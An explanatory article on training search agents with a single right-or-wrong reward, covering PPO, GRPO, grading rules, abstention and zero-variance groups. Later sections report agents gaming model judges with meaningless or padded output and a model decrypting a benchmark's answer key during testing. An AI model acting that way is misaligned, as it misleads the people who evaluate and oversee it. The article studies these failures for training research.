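# Training web-search agents with a single right-or-wrong reward: sparse feedback, credit assignment and training instability

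## How is a search agent trained from one reward at the end?

A web-search agent is a language model that answers questions by searching. It writes a query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. Commercial "deep research" tools are more elaborate, but they use the same basic loop as a small academic model that searches a stored copy of Wikipedia.

Earlier systems, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), mostly searched once, using the user's question as the query, and added the results to the model's input before it answered. This works when a single passage holds the answer but tends to fail when the answer depends on several linked facts. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) that this is because the second query has to contain a name that only the first retrieved passage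 supplies.

The model has to learn when to search, what to type and when to stop. Developers can give it worked examples to imitate, or they can use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many questions, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable. The simplest version grades only the final answer, giving 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and does not score individual searches. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that this grade alone was enough to train a working agent. Its method became a common starting point for later work, and *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) treats it as the representative baseline.

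### One question from start to finish

Jin and colleagues print a complete attempt, or rollout, by an agent they trained from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters. The agent had to find the city and state where the singer behind a women's perfume called Curious was born. This is a two-hop question because the agent must first identify the singer from the perfume, then find the singer's birthplace.

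The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning, any search queries and its final answer in separate pairs of tags. Ordinary software monitors the output. When the model closes a query tag, the software pauses it, sends the query to the search engine, pastes the returned passages into the text and lets the model continue. If the model stops without writing a query or an answer, the software inserts a line telling the model that its action was incorrect and that it should think again.

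In the printed rollout, the model first reasons that it must identify the singer and searches for information about the fragrance. The search returns a passage naming Britney Spears. The model then searches for her birthplace and gets a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. It now has the answer, but it runs a third search, for the location of McComb, before answering "McComb, Mississippi". The grader finds that this string matches the reference answer and returns a reward of 1. Jin and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning without a search engine. That model guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston, which earns 0.

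Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model verifying its own conclusion. But the model wrote that it still had to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" is, which reads more like confusion. The reward is the same in either case. The extra search was also risky. The recipe allows at most four actions and the model had now used three, so one more search instead of an answer would have ended the rollout with a score of 0.

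### Turning a grade into an update

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. In reinforcement learning, these probabilities are called the policy, written π. The context so far, including any passages the search engine has returned, is the state s, and the token the model picks is the action a. For any token in a finished rollout, the training software can compute the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would make that token more likely in that context, written ∇ log π(a | s).

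Policy-gradient methods add up these directions over all the tokens, giving each one a weight. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the most common form as

ĝ = average over t of [ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where Aₜ is the advantage of token t, meaning how much better things turned out than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the token more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. The search engine appears nowhere in the formula except through the text it contributed to the state. This matters in practice, because one cannot differentiate through a search engine, and that rules out ordinary end-to-end gradient descent.

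Subtracting a baseline, the reward one could have expected, fixes two problems with using the raw reward as the weight. With the raw reward, a wrong answer would have a weight of zero and contribute nothing to the update, and a correct answer to a trivial question would count as much as a correct answer to a hard one. The baseline also makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The two dominant algorithms in this field differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline.

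**Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)**, the method of Schulman and colleagues, computes each token's advantage using a critic, a second network that takes a partial rollout and predicts the reward still to come. Under the settings in Search-R1, and leaving aside any penalty terms, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Suppose the critic puts the chance of success at 0.3 when the perfume question first appears, and at 0.9 once the passage about Spears's birthplace has arrived. If the answer is correct and the reward is 1, the tokens of the first query get an advantage of 0.7 and the tokens of the final answer get 0.1. A good critic can therefore spread credit unevenly along a rollout, but the critic's predictions may not be accurate.

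PPO's other contribution concerns reuse. Rollouts are expensive, so one would like to take several update steps on the same batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer quite the one that produced the data. PPO keeps track of the drift with the importance ratio ρ, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Then it maximises, for each token,

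min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

with ε typically at 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the update has no reason to push its probability above 0.12. If its advantage is negative, there is no reason to push it below 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the clipping one-sided: when a well-rewarded token has somehow drifted down to 0.05, the clip does not apply and the gradient pulls it back up.

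Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on update size. These results show why a limit is useful, but they are weak evidence about the right limit for a language model because the networks were tiny and the tasks were so different.

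Language-model training usually adds a second restraint, the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Its weight can be very small, such as 0.001 in Search-R1.

**GRPO.** *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives two reasons for dropping PPO's critic. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and compute, and it has to predict success at every token when the only real score arrives after the last one. Group Relative Policy Optimization instead samples several rollouts for the same question and uses their rewards as the baseline. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)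 notes, this leaves two copies of the model in memory where PPO needs three. It also requires many more samples per question, because a rollout's advantage now depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other rollouts. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question and Search-R1 used 5.

For rollout i with reward Rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

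and every token that the model wrote in that rollout receives this same number.

Suppose the model attempts the perfume question five times, and two attempts end in the correct answer, McComb, Mississippi. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about +1.22, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about −0.82. (The sample standard deviation, which divides by four instead of five, would give +1.10 and −0.73. The published equation doesn't specify which to use.) Training then makes every query and line of reasoning in the two correct rollouts more likely, including any pointless third search, and everything in the other three less likely.

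A rollout's advantage in GRPO depends on the success rate of its group. If only one rollout in five is correct, it gets +2.00 and the four failures get −0.50 each. If four are correct, they get +0.50 each and the failure gets −2.00. Rollouts with the rarer outcome therefore get advantages that are larger in magnitude.

GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but handles the KL penalty differently. Language-model versions of PPO usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it to the training loss so that it doesn't complicate the advantage calculation. Jin and colleagues tried both algorithms and made PPO their default because its reward stayed stable in long runs, while GRPO's collapsed.

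### The Search-R1 recipe

The rest of Search-R1 is deliberately simple. The reward, called exact match, is 1 if the final answer is the same string as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Search-R1 gives no bonus for correct formatting, because the models already used the tags well enough, and it doesn't use a second neural network to judge answers. The search engine uses a fixed index of Wikipedia from 2018. E5, a model that turns queries and passages into vectors, finds the three passages most similar to each query. With a fixed index, there are no search fees and the same query always returns the same text, which isn't guaranteed on the live web.

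The 7B model's average accuracy was highest with three retrieved passages, at 0.431, compared with 0.375 with one and 0.400 with five. Jin and colleagues suspect that one passage too often misses the needed fact, while five add enough noise that the model relies less on what it retrieves.

Only the masking of retrieved text is specific to search. A rollout mixes the model's own words with passages from Wikipedia, and a standard implementation computes its loss over the whole sequence. It would therefore train the model to reproduce an encyclopedia entry on the fragrance after a successful attempt at the perfume question, and train it away from the same entry after a failed one. Neither update makes sense, because the model didn't write the entry. Search-R1 gives every retrieved token a weight of zero in the loss, but keeps the passages in the context, where they still influence what the model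 writes next.

Jin and colleagues tested this by training with and without the mask, using PPO. For the 7B model, average accuracy over seven test sets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without, and the masked version scored higher on all seven. For a 3B model, the averages were 0.303 and 0.262. They describe the benefit as consistent, which is slightly too strong for the 3B model because the unmasked version did marginally better on two of the harder sets. On one of those, it scored 0.104 against 0.088, a difference of two questions out of 125. They report a single score for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs, but the gap at 7B is large and the reason for it is easy to see.

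The table below gives the overall results as average exact match over the same seven sets. Where a model had two variants, the table shows the better one.

| Model size | One search, then answer (RAG) | Reinforcement learning, no search | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.270 | 0.229 | 0.325 |
| 7B | 0.304 | 0.276 | 0.431 |
| 14B | 0.281 | 0.357 | 0.479 |

The models in the middle column are the control. They were trained on the same questions with a similar reinforcement-learning procedure but had no search engine, so the difference between the last two columns is roughly the gain from learning to search. Jayadas and colleagues later tested two of the published 3B models with their own evaluation software and got scores within 2.5 percentage points of the originals.

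Two other groups published similar recipes in the same month, March 2025. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO and masked the retrieved text, but gave partial credit for answers that shared words with the reference, and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. Its models were trained on one dataset and also improved on three others. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) split training into two stages. In the first, on 350 questions, the model earned half a point for searching at least once and half a point for correct formatting, whatever it answered. The answer counted only in the second stage, again with partial credit for shared words, and badly formatted output lost two points. *R1-Searcher* used a modified form of Reinforce++, which like GRPO has no critic, and also masked the retrieved documents.

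### The test sets

Nearly all of this work reports scores on some or all of the same seven collections of questions. Three of them mostly need a single fact:

- **Natural Questions (NQ)** consists of real queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia.
- **TriviaQA** collects questions written by trivia enthusiasts.
- **PopQA** asks about people, places and works ranging from famous to obscure, and its answers are usually short names.

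The other four are multi-hop sets, where one fact leads to the next:

- **HotpotQA** has questions that connect two Wikipedia articles, 7,405 of them in the portion used for testing.
- **2WikiMultiHopQA** draws on Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata, needs two to four hops, and has 12,576 test questions.
- **MuSiQue** chains single-fact questions into sequences of two to four hops. Its 2,417 test questions are generally the hardest of the seven sets, and the 7B Search-R1 model got only 0.196 on them.
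- **Bamboogle** is a set of 125 handwritten two-hop questions that a popular search engine could not answer directly.

Search-R1 trained on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, so the other five datasets test whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar material. Published averages usually give each dataset equal weight, so Bamboogle's 125 questions count as much as 2WikiMultiHopQA's 12,576, and a single Bamboogle answer moves that dataset's score by 0.8 points. This alone is reason to be somewhat wary of small differences in an average.

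BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a much harder test. People wrote its 1,266 questions to have short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the benchmark's creators confirmed that existing models, including an early version of OpenAI's own research agent, could not solve them. An agent may have to visit tens or even hundreds of websites for one answer, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025).

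This benchmark is much harder than the Wikipedia sets. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), a version that replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, reports scores of 3.86% for Search-R1 and 55.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 when both use the same keyword-based search engine. Top scores on the original benchmark have since risen a lot. In October 2026, Steel.dev's leaderboard listed GPT-6 Astra at 91.5% and a system of four cooperating GPT-5.6 Sol agents at 92.2%.

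### Why settle for a single reward?

The main attraction of training from one final reward is that it requires little. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe that a question, a reference answer and a reliable way of comparing answers are enough, without an expert's record of how to reach the answer. Such records are costly to produce for multi-step research, and Chen and colleagues say that labelling the intermediate steps is often impractical. The older question-answering datasets, by contrast, already contain tens of thousands of questions with answers.

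Imitation has other drawbacks besides its price. A model that copies expert traces tends to learn one way of breaking up a problem. Because it always continues from the expert's correct steps during training, it also gets little practice at recovering from its own bad queries. In reinforcement learning, the agent works from whatever its own queries return, including useless results, and a correct answer earns the same reward even after a poor start.

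A reward for the answer alone also leaves the agent to learn how to search and how often. To keep that choice open, Jin and colleagues limited their prompt to the required format, with no instruction to reflect or to favour any strategy. Their 7B model learned to search more often during training, although the reward included no term for searching. Jayadas and colleagues saw the opposite in a model of 0.8 billion parameters. In their best run, which gave partial credit for overlapping words, searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4 while average exact match rose from 0.092 to 0.352. They suspect that a cap on rollout length caused the drop in searches, since an agent that searches until it hits the cap never gets to answer.

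Li and colleagues set two conditions. The model must not be able to answer the questions from memory, or it has no reason to search, and the grade must be easy to compute, stable and objective.

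## How is an answer graded, and what does each grading rule reward?

To compute a reward, a program has to decide whether the agent's answer means the same as a reference answer. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the usual methods into fixed rules, such as exact match and token F1, and judgements by a second language model.

Search-R1 grades answers by **exact match**, a string comparison. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines a match as an answer that equals any of several accepted references after normalisation (clean-up steps such as lowercasing and removing punctuation).

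**Token F1** gives partial credit for shared words. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R).

**A model judge** is a language model that receives the question, the answer and the reference, and decides whether the answer is correct. A typical prompt, printed in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), tells the judge to extract the final answer, look only for meaningful differences from the reference, and reply yes or no. It also tells the judge not to solve the problem itself.

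For the perfume question, with the reference answer "McComb, Mississippi", three answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Judge, if it makes no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| mccomb mississippi | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| McComb, MS | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi", exact match gives 0 to both the right town with an abbreviated state and the wrong town with the right state. Token F1 gives both answers 0.5, because each shares one of its two words with the reference. The full sentence "She was born in McComb, Mississippi" also gets 0.5, because only two of its six words appear in the reference.

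GRPO can turn this partial credit into a large advantage for a wrong answer. Suppose one of five rollouts answers "Jackson, Mississippi" and the other four answer "Houston, Texas". Under exact match, all five get 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Under token F1, the Jackson rollout gets 0.5 and the others get 0. Its advantage is then +2.00, the same as a lone correct answer would get, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. Reinforcing the Jackson answer may still be useful, because an agent that gets the state right has probably identified the right singer, but token F1 only counts matching words.

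Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, give strictness and misleading overlap as their two reasons for preferring a judge. They trained a 7B agent on the live web with token F1 as the reward, then replaced F1 with verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model. Over three runs, training with the judge produced a substantially better agent. However, a stronger Gemini model graded the test, and it agreed with the training judge 97.62% of the time, so the judge-trained agent had the advantage of being trained and tested under nearly the same grading. The researchers also checked 100 of the test verdicts by hand and found strong agreement.

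None of these rules can make up for a bad reference answer. One question in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* is when the first Curious George book came out. The reference answer is 1939, but the passage the agent retrieved gives 1941, so an agent that follows its evidence scores 0. A judge with the prompt above would also have to mark 1941 wrong, because the prompt doesn't allow it to argue for any answer other than the reference. When Wan and colleagues had a stronger model screen their test questions for faulty reference answers, only 83 of Bamboogle's 125 questions passed.

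### When the agent stops answering

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing score trained a better agent than partial credit did. They trained Qwen2.5 models with PPO on Search-R1's training questions and changed only the reward. The table gives averages over the seven test sets.

| Reward during training | 7B, exact match | 7B, token F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, token F1 |
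|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Agents trained on plain F1 scored lower than agents trained on exact match, even when F1 was the measure. The F1 runs lost reward because fewer rollouts contained an answer. In the training curves, the share of rollouts with an answer fell sharply as reward fell, while accuracy among those rollouts stayed fairly steady. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance.

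Their explanation is that a missing answer and a wrong answer both score 0, so the policy learns to give no answer and avoids the effort of complex reasoning. This is incomplete, because the reward includes no penalty for effort, and any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than no answer. Exact match also gives 0 in both cases, yet the exact-match runs didn't fail in this way.

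Because a wrong answer and no answer score the same, the reward gives the agent no reason to answer a question it always gets wrong. If an update happens to make answers rarer, training on those questions doesn't correct it. As answers become rarer, there are also fewer correct ones to pull the policy back, and PPO's critic learns to predict a reward near 0, so a rollout without an answer no longer looks worse than expected. This doesn't explain why the decline started under F1 but not under exact match. The F1-trained model wrote slightly longer answers early on (a mean length of 2.85 against 2.42), but nobody has shown that this matters.

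The remedy was to subtract 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered. A wrong answer then scores higher than a missing one, even on a question the agent can't get right. In a GRPO group with three wrong answers and two missing ones, for example, the second penalty would change the advantages from zero to +0.82 for the wrong answers and −1.22 for the missing ones. These experiments used PPO, which doesn't rescale rewards within a group, so the penalty still favored wrong answers over missing ones, but less strongly.

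The penalties clearly fixed F1 training, but it is less certain that F1 with penalties is better than exact match. At 7B, its entire lead comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, and without that dataset both average 0.433. The 3B result is more convincing because F1 with penalties scored higher on all seven datasets. However, Xu and colleagues report no run that adds the same penalties to exact match, which might have improved it too, and they don't report how much scores varied across repeated runs.

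### The opposite result in a small model

Jayadas and colleagues found that exact match was the worst of three rewards for training Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO on MuSiQue. The other two were token F1 and token F1 with ReSearch's floor of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. The researchers ran each version with three random seeds, which set the data order and rollout sampling. All nine runs reached step 180, and the table shows the best average exact match up to that point.

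| Reward during training | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Token F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

If the reward made no difference, exact match would still come last at all three seeds with probability 1/27, or about 0.037, and the probability that any one of the three rewards would do so is 0.111. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same test questions they used to report its score, which could bias the results. They say that only the 6.9-point gap between exact match and plain F1 at seed 44 is clearly larger than this possible bias. That gap had narrowed by step 310, when the exact-match run reached 0.318, compared with 0.309 for the run with the floor and 0.352 for plain F1, so runs trained with exact match may simply improve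 more slowly at first.

Training curves can't be compared directly across the three versions, because each reward has its own scale. At the first measurement, the versions had nearly the same rate of exact matches, between 4.5% and 4.8%, but their mean rewards were 0.045 for exact match, 0.072 for F1 and 0.113 for F1 with the floor. The last was highest because the floor gave some reward to wrong answers that were well formatted.

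The exact-match model did worse mainly because it often failed to finish. On the four multi-hop test sets, 22.8% of its rollouts ended without an answer, against 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, it was the most accurate of the three, at 0.386. So in both studies the reward that did worse produced an agent that too often gave no answer, but that reward was F1 in one study and exact match in the other.

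The small-model result is easier to explain. Under exact match, finishing with a wrong answer gets the same reward as running out of space, while F1 often gives some reward for finishing. Jayadas and colleagues also suspect that exact matches are so rare at this size that many groups contain only zero rewards. But if F1 encourages agents to finish, it should also have protected the models that Xu and colleagues trained.

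To reconcile the results, Jayadas and colleagues suggest that F1 does worse than exact match only when answer avoidance sets in. They argue that model size doesn't determine whether this happens, since R1-Searcher found F1 better than exact match at 7B, and that the formatting floor doesn't either, since their own model didn't collapse without it. They leave the cause of the avoidance open, so their suggestion describes the disagreement fairly but hardly explains it.

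The studies differ in several other ways, including the training algorithm, the questions, the model generation and the maximum response length. Training length may also explain the different results. Xu and colleagues' F1 run was stable for its first 250 steps, whereas the small-model comparison stops at step 180 and only one seed was trained past step 230. The step counts aren't exactly comparable because the studies use different numbers of questions per step, but the small model may not have trained for long enough to collapse.

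### Guessing and admitting ignorance

A right-or-wrong reward also encourages guessing. Suppose the agent has searched without finding anything decisive, and its best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Guessing has an expected reward of 0.1, while answering "I don't know" earns 0. Because wrong answers aren't penalized, abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

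In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by comparing Qwen2.5-7B before and after ReSearch training. They told both versions to reply "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. The original model did so on 18.75% of questions and the trained one on 3.65%. Accuracy on all questions rose from 41.25% to 51.25%, but precision, the accuracy on questions the model chose to answer, rose only from 50.76% to 53.24%. The test had just 80 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction of the changes is what we would expect from this reward.

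One remedy is to reward the agent for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns a reward of r, the agent should answer only when its chance of being right is above r. In practice, r is hard to choose. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7B agent with GRPO and a fixed abstention reward of only 0.05. The agent ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions and answering none correctly.

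GRPO's normalisation probably contributed, because it gives a lone abstention among four wrong answers the same advantage whether the abstention earns 0.05 or 1. An untrained agent produces many groups with no correct answer, so it can learn to abstain before it learns to search. An agent that had first imitated 5,000 worked examples was less fragile, and refused 23.9% of questions when abstaining earned a fixed reward of 0.2.

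Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. They first measure how often an already trained agent answers the question correctly, p, and then set the reward to 1 − p^γ. With γ at 0.2, the reward is about 0.13 on a question that the agent gets right half the time, and about 0.45 on one that it gets right 5% of the time. Answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the success rate is roughly one in four. A further term lowers the reward for abstaining when the agent abstains more often than these estimates imply and raises it when the agent abstains less often.

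Liu and colleagues give a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", but only if none of the eight rollouts for that question is correct, so an abstention never competes with a correct answer in the same group. They switch this reward off for most of the early training, while accuracy is still rising, and later for questions on which the rollouts give many different answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Precision | Questions refused |
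|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B: nothing for abstaining | 55.2% | 55.9% | 1.2% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 64.9% | 23.9% |
| Reward set per question | 52.9% | 66.2% | 19.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, 3B: nothing for abstaining | 45.1% | 45.1% | about 0% |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |
| Reward only when the whole group fails | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |

Both adaptive methods lower accuracy only slightly. Per 100 questions, the version from Zhang and colleagues gives about two fewer correct answers and about 16 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile wherever a wrong answer does real harm. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would still rank it below the agent that guesses.

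Some of the abstentions were on questions that an agent could have answered. Liu and colleagues gave an agent trained only for correctness five tries at the questions their own agent had declined, and it failed on about three-quarters of them but answered the rest. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler idea, adding unanswerable questions to the training data, but the results were inconsistent. When such questions made up 30% of the data, an agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of the test questions, while one first trained by imitation refused 1.8%.

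### When the judge is wrong

A model judge can recognise that "McComb, MS" is correct, but it also makes mistakes that a string comparison wouldn't. If all five answers in a group are wrong and the judge accepts one, GRPO gives that answer the same large advantage it would give a lone correct answer.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied such errors in programming, where tests can check whether a program is right. They corrupted grades at random while training an 8B model. Inverting every grade in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens with probability p < 1/2, and clipping is ignored, the average update is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so it shrinks but keeps its direction. With 20% of groups inverted, the model's score late in training was within one percentage point of the clean run's 0.890, although the confidence interval includes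 a loss of nearly three points. Errors in the grades of individual programs were more harmful because they change which rollouts in a group score highest. With a 10% rate of such errors, runs peaked at 0.864, compared with 0.900 with clean grades.

Real judges were less predictable. The best score was 0.871 with a 30B model as the judge and 0.704 with a 4B model. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, but more of the programs the smaller one accepted were wrong. As training continued, the smaller judge's grades kept rising while the true score fell. This is what one would expect if the policy was learning to write programs that the judge would accept, whether or not they were correct. However, Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once, and programs aren't search answers.

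Researchers have seen agents do this in search tasks. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to put increasingly complex code in its output. The code overwhelmed the judge, which accepted wrong results until the researchers added a check on style. In *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025), an agent padded its reasoning with phrases that sounded relevant, and the judge gave partial credit for names the agent had never mentioned, so the researchers went back to matching strings.

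In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), many judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, gave passing grades to short, meaningless responses even though they had the correct answer to compare against. Random errors mostly weaken the training signal, but a policy can learn to exploit a repeatable error like this one. An agreement rate such as 97.62% is also only partly reassuring, because it was measured on the answers the agent gave at the time, and training changes those answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore proposes screening a judge before training by predicting which of its known flaws a policy would come to exploit.

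### When the answer is already online

Even perfectly accurate grading doesn't show whether an agent worked out an answer or found it in an answer key. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaked answers on six medical benchmarks, mostly using Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent. The agent retrieved a page containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it retrieved such a page and 79% just after. These figures somewhat exaggerate the jump, because the researchers counted a turn with no provisional answer as wrong.

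The effect on the final score can be much smaller, because the agent would have answered some of these questions correctly anyway. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

The OECD incident entry *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (March 2026) describes a more deliberate case. During a BrowseComp test, Anthropic's model worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. According to The Decoder, it identified the benchmark by going through a list of known ones. Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions of various kinds in its multi-agent test, blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. Eight of the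 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

These incidents happened in testing, where they inflate a score, but in training they would also change how the agent searches. Exact match, token F1 and a judge would all give a leaked answer full marks because it matches the reference, and the update would make the agent more likely to repeat the queries that found it. Search-R1 largely avoids this problem because it searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which contains no answer keys. An agent that trains on the live web could find leaked answers unless its developers block the pages that contain them.

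## When does a right-or-wrong reward teach nothing?

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all five attempts at the perfume question end in "Houston, Texas" (reward 0), or all five end in "McComb, Mississippi" (reward 1), each reward equals the group mean and every rollout gets an advantage of 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) With three searches per rollout, the group would have used 15 searches, and the reward would have had no effect on the model.

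When an agent's attempts at a question are all correct or all wrong, they form a zero-variance group, which gives no training signal. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this loss of signal advantage collapse. An all-correct group wastes computing time, but the agent can already answer the question. An all-wrong group is more serious because the agent still has to learn how to answer the question.

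A zero-variance group can still affect training through the KL penalty, which doesn't depend on the reward. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how this happens when each batch of rollouts is reused for several updates. Once the mixed groups have moved the policy, the penalty on the all-wrong groups pulls it back toward the policy that produced the rollouts. This may steady training, but it gives no information about how to answer the question. Switching to PPO doesn't solve the problem, because once the critic predicts a reward near 0 for a question, failures on it also have an advantage near 0.

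### How often is a group mixed?

Suppose the agent answers a question correctly with probability p, and the n rollouts in a group succeed or fail independently. They are all correct with probability pⁿ and all wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a mixed group is whatever remains:

P(mixed) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate p | n = 5 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 8% | 28% |
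| 0.05 | 23% | 34% | 81% |
| 0.20 | 67% | 83% | over 99% |
| 0.50 | 94% | 99% | over 99% |

Search-R1 used GRPO with groups of five rollouts. If the agent answers a question correctly 5% of the time, only 23% of such groups will be mixed, because the chance of five failures is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The share rises to 34% with eight rollouts and 81% with 32. The percentages are the same for a question the agent gets right 95% of the time. Small groups are therefore rarely mixed for hard questions early in training or for mastered questions later.

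The formula is too optimistic for search because rollouts for the same question aren't fully independent. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Mixed Groups* that rollouts all fail together if they send the same query and read the same page, and the answer isn't on it. Eight rollouts may then provide little more information than one.

The problem is common in search training. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TSPO*, trained a 7B agent with groups of five rollouts, and at least 40% of groups were all wrong throughout training. All-correct groups became more common, but they mostly replaced mixed ones. Search-R1's agent, built on the same model, scores about 38.5% on the two datasets it trained on. If every question had that chance of success and rollouts were independent, only about 9% of groups (0.615⁵) would be all wrong. The much higher measured share suggests that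 the agent almost always fails on many questions, or that rollouts often fail together.

In *FALCA*, Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that about 66% of groups had zero variance when they trained an agent for long searches. They attribute this to difficult questions and to rollouts that hit limits on time, turns or length. Their figure includes all-correct groups, so it isn't directly comparable with the 40%.

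How much this harms the final agent is harder to measure. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems and relative performance across training checkpoints. But a weaker model will fail on more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that the all-wrong groups harmed training.

### When only one rollout succeeds

On a hard question, even the mixed groups give a poor signal, because most of them contain a single success. With one success in n rollouts, the mean reward is 1/n and the standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n. The successful rollout's advantage is therefore

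(1 − 1/n) / (√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1)

and each failure gets −1/√(n − 1). For five rollouts these are +2.00 and −0.50, as in the earlier example. For eight they are +2.65 and −0.38, and for 32 they are +5.57 and −0.18. The one success always has as much weight as all the failures combined.

When only one rollout in a group succeeds, training reinforces whatever that rollout happened to contain. It may have found the relevant passage, or it may have run three useless searches and guessed. Another group for the same question might contain a different success, or none at all. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't bias the estimate, because the advantages still sum to zero, but it makes the update depend heavily on luck.

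Larger groups reduce the noise. At a 5% success rate, about 90% of mixed groups contain just one success when the group has five rollouts, compared with 83% with eight rollouts and 40% with 32. A lone success gets a larger advantage in a larger group, but GRPO averages over the rollouts, so its weight in the question's update falls from 0.40 with five rollouts to 0.17 with 32.

### Finding more mixed groups

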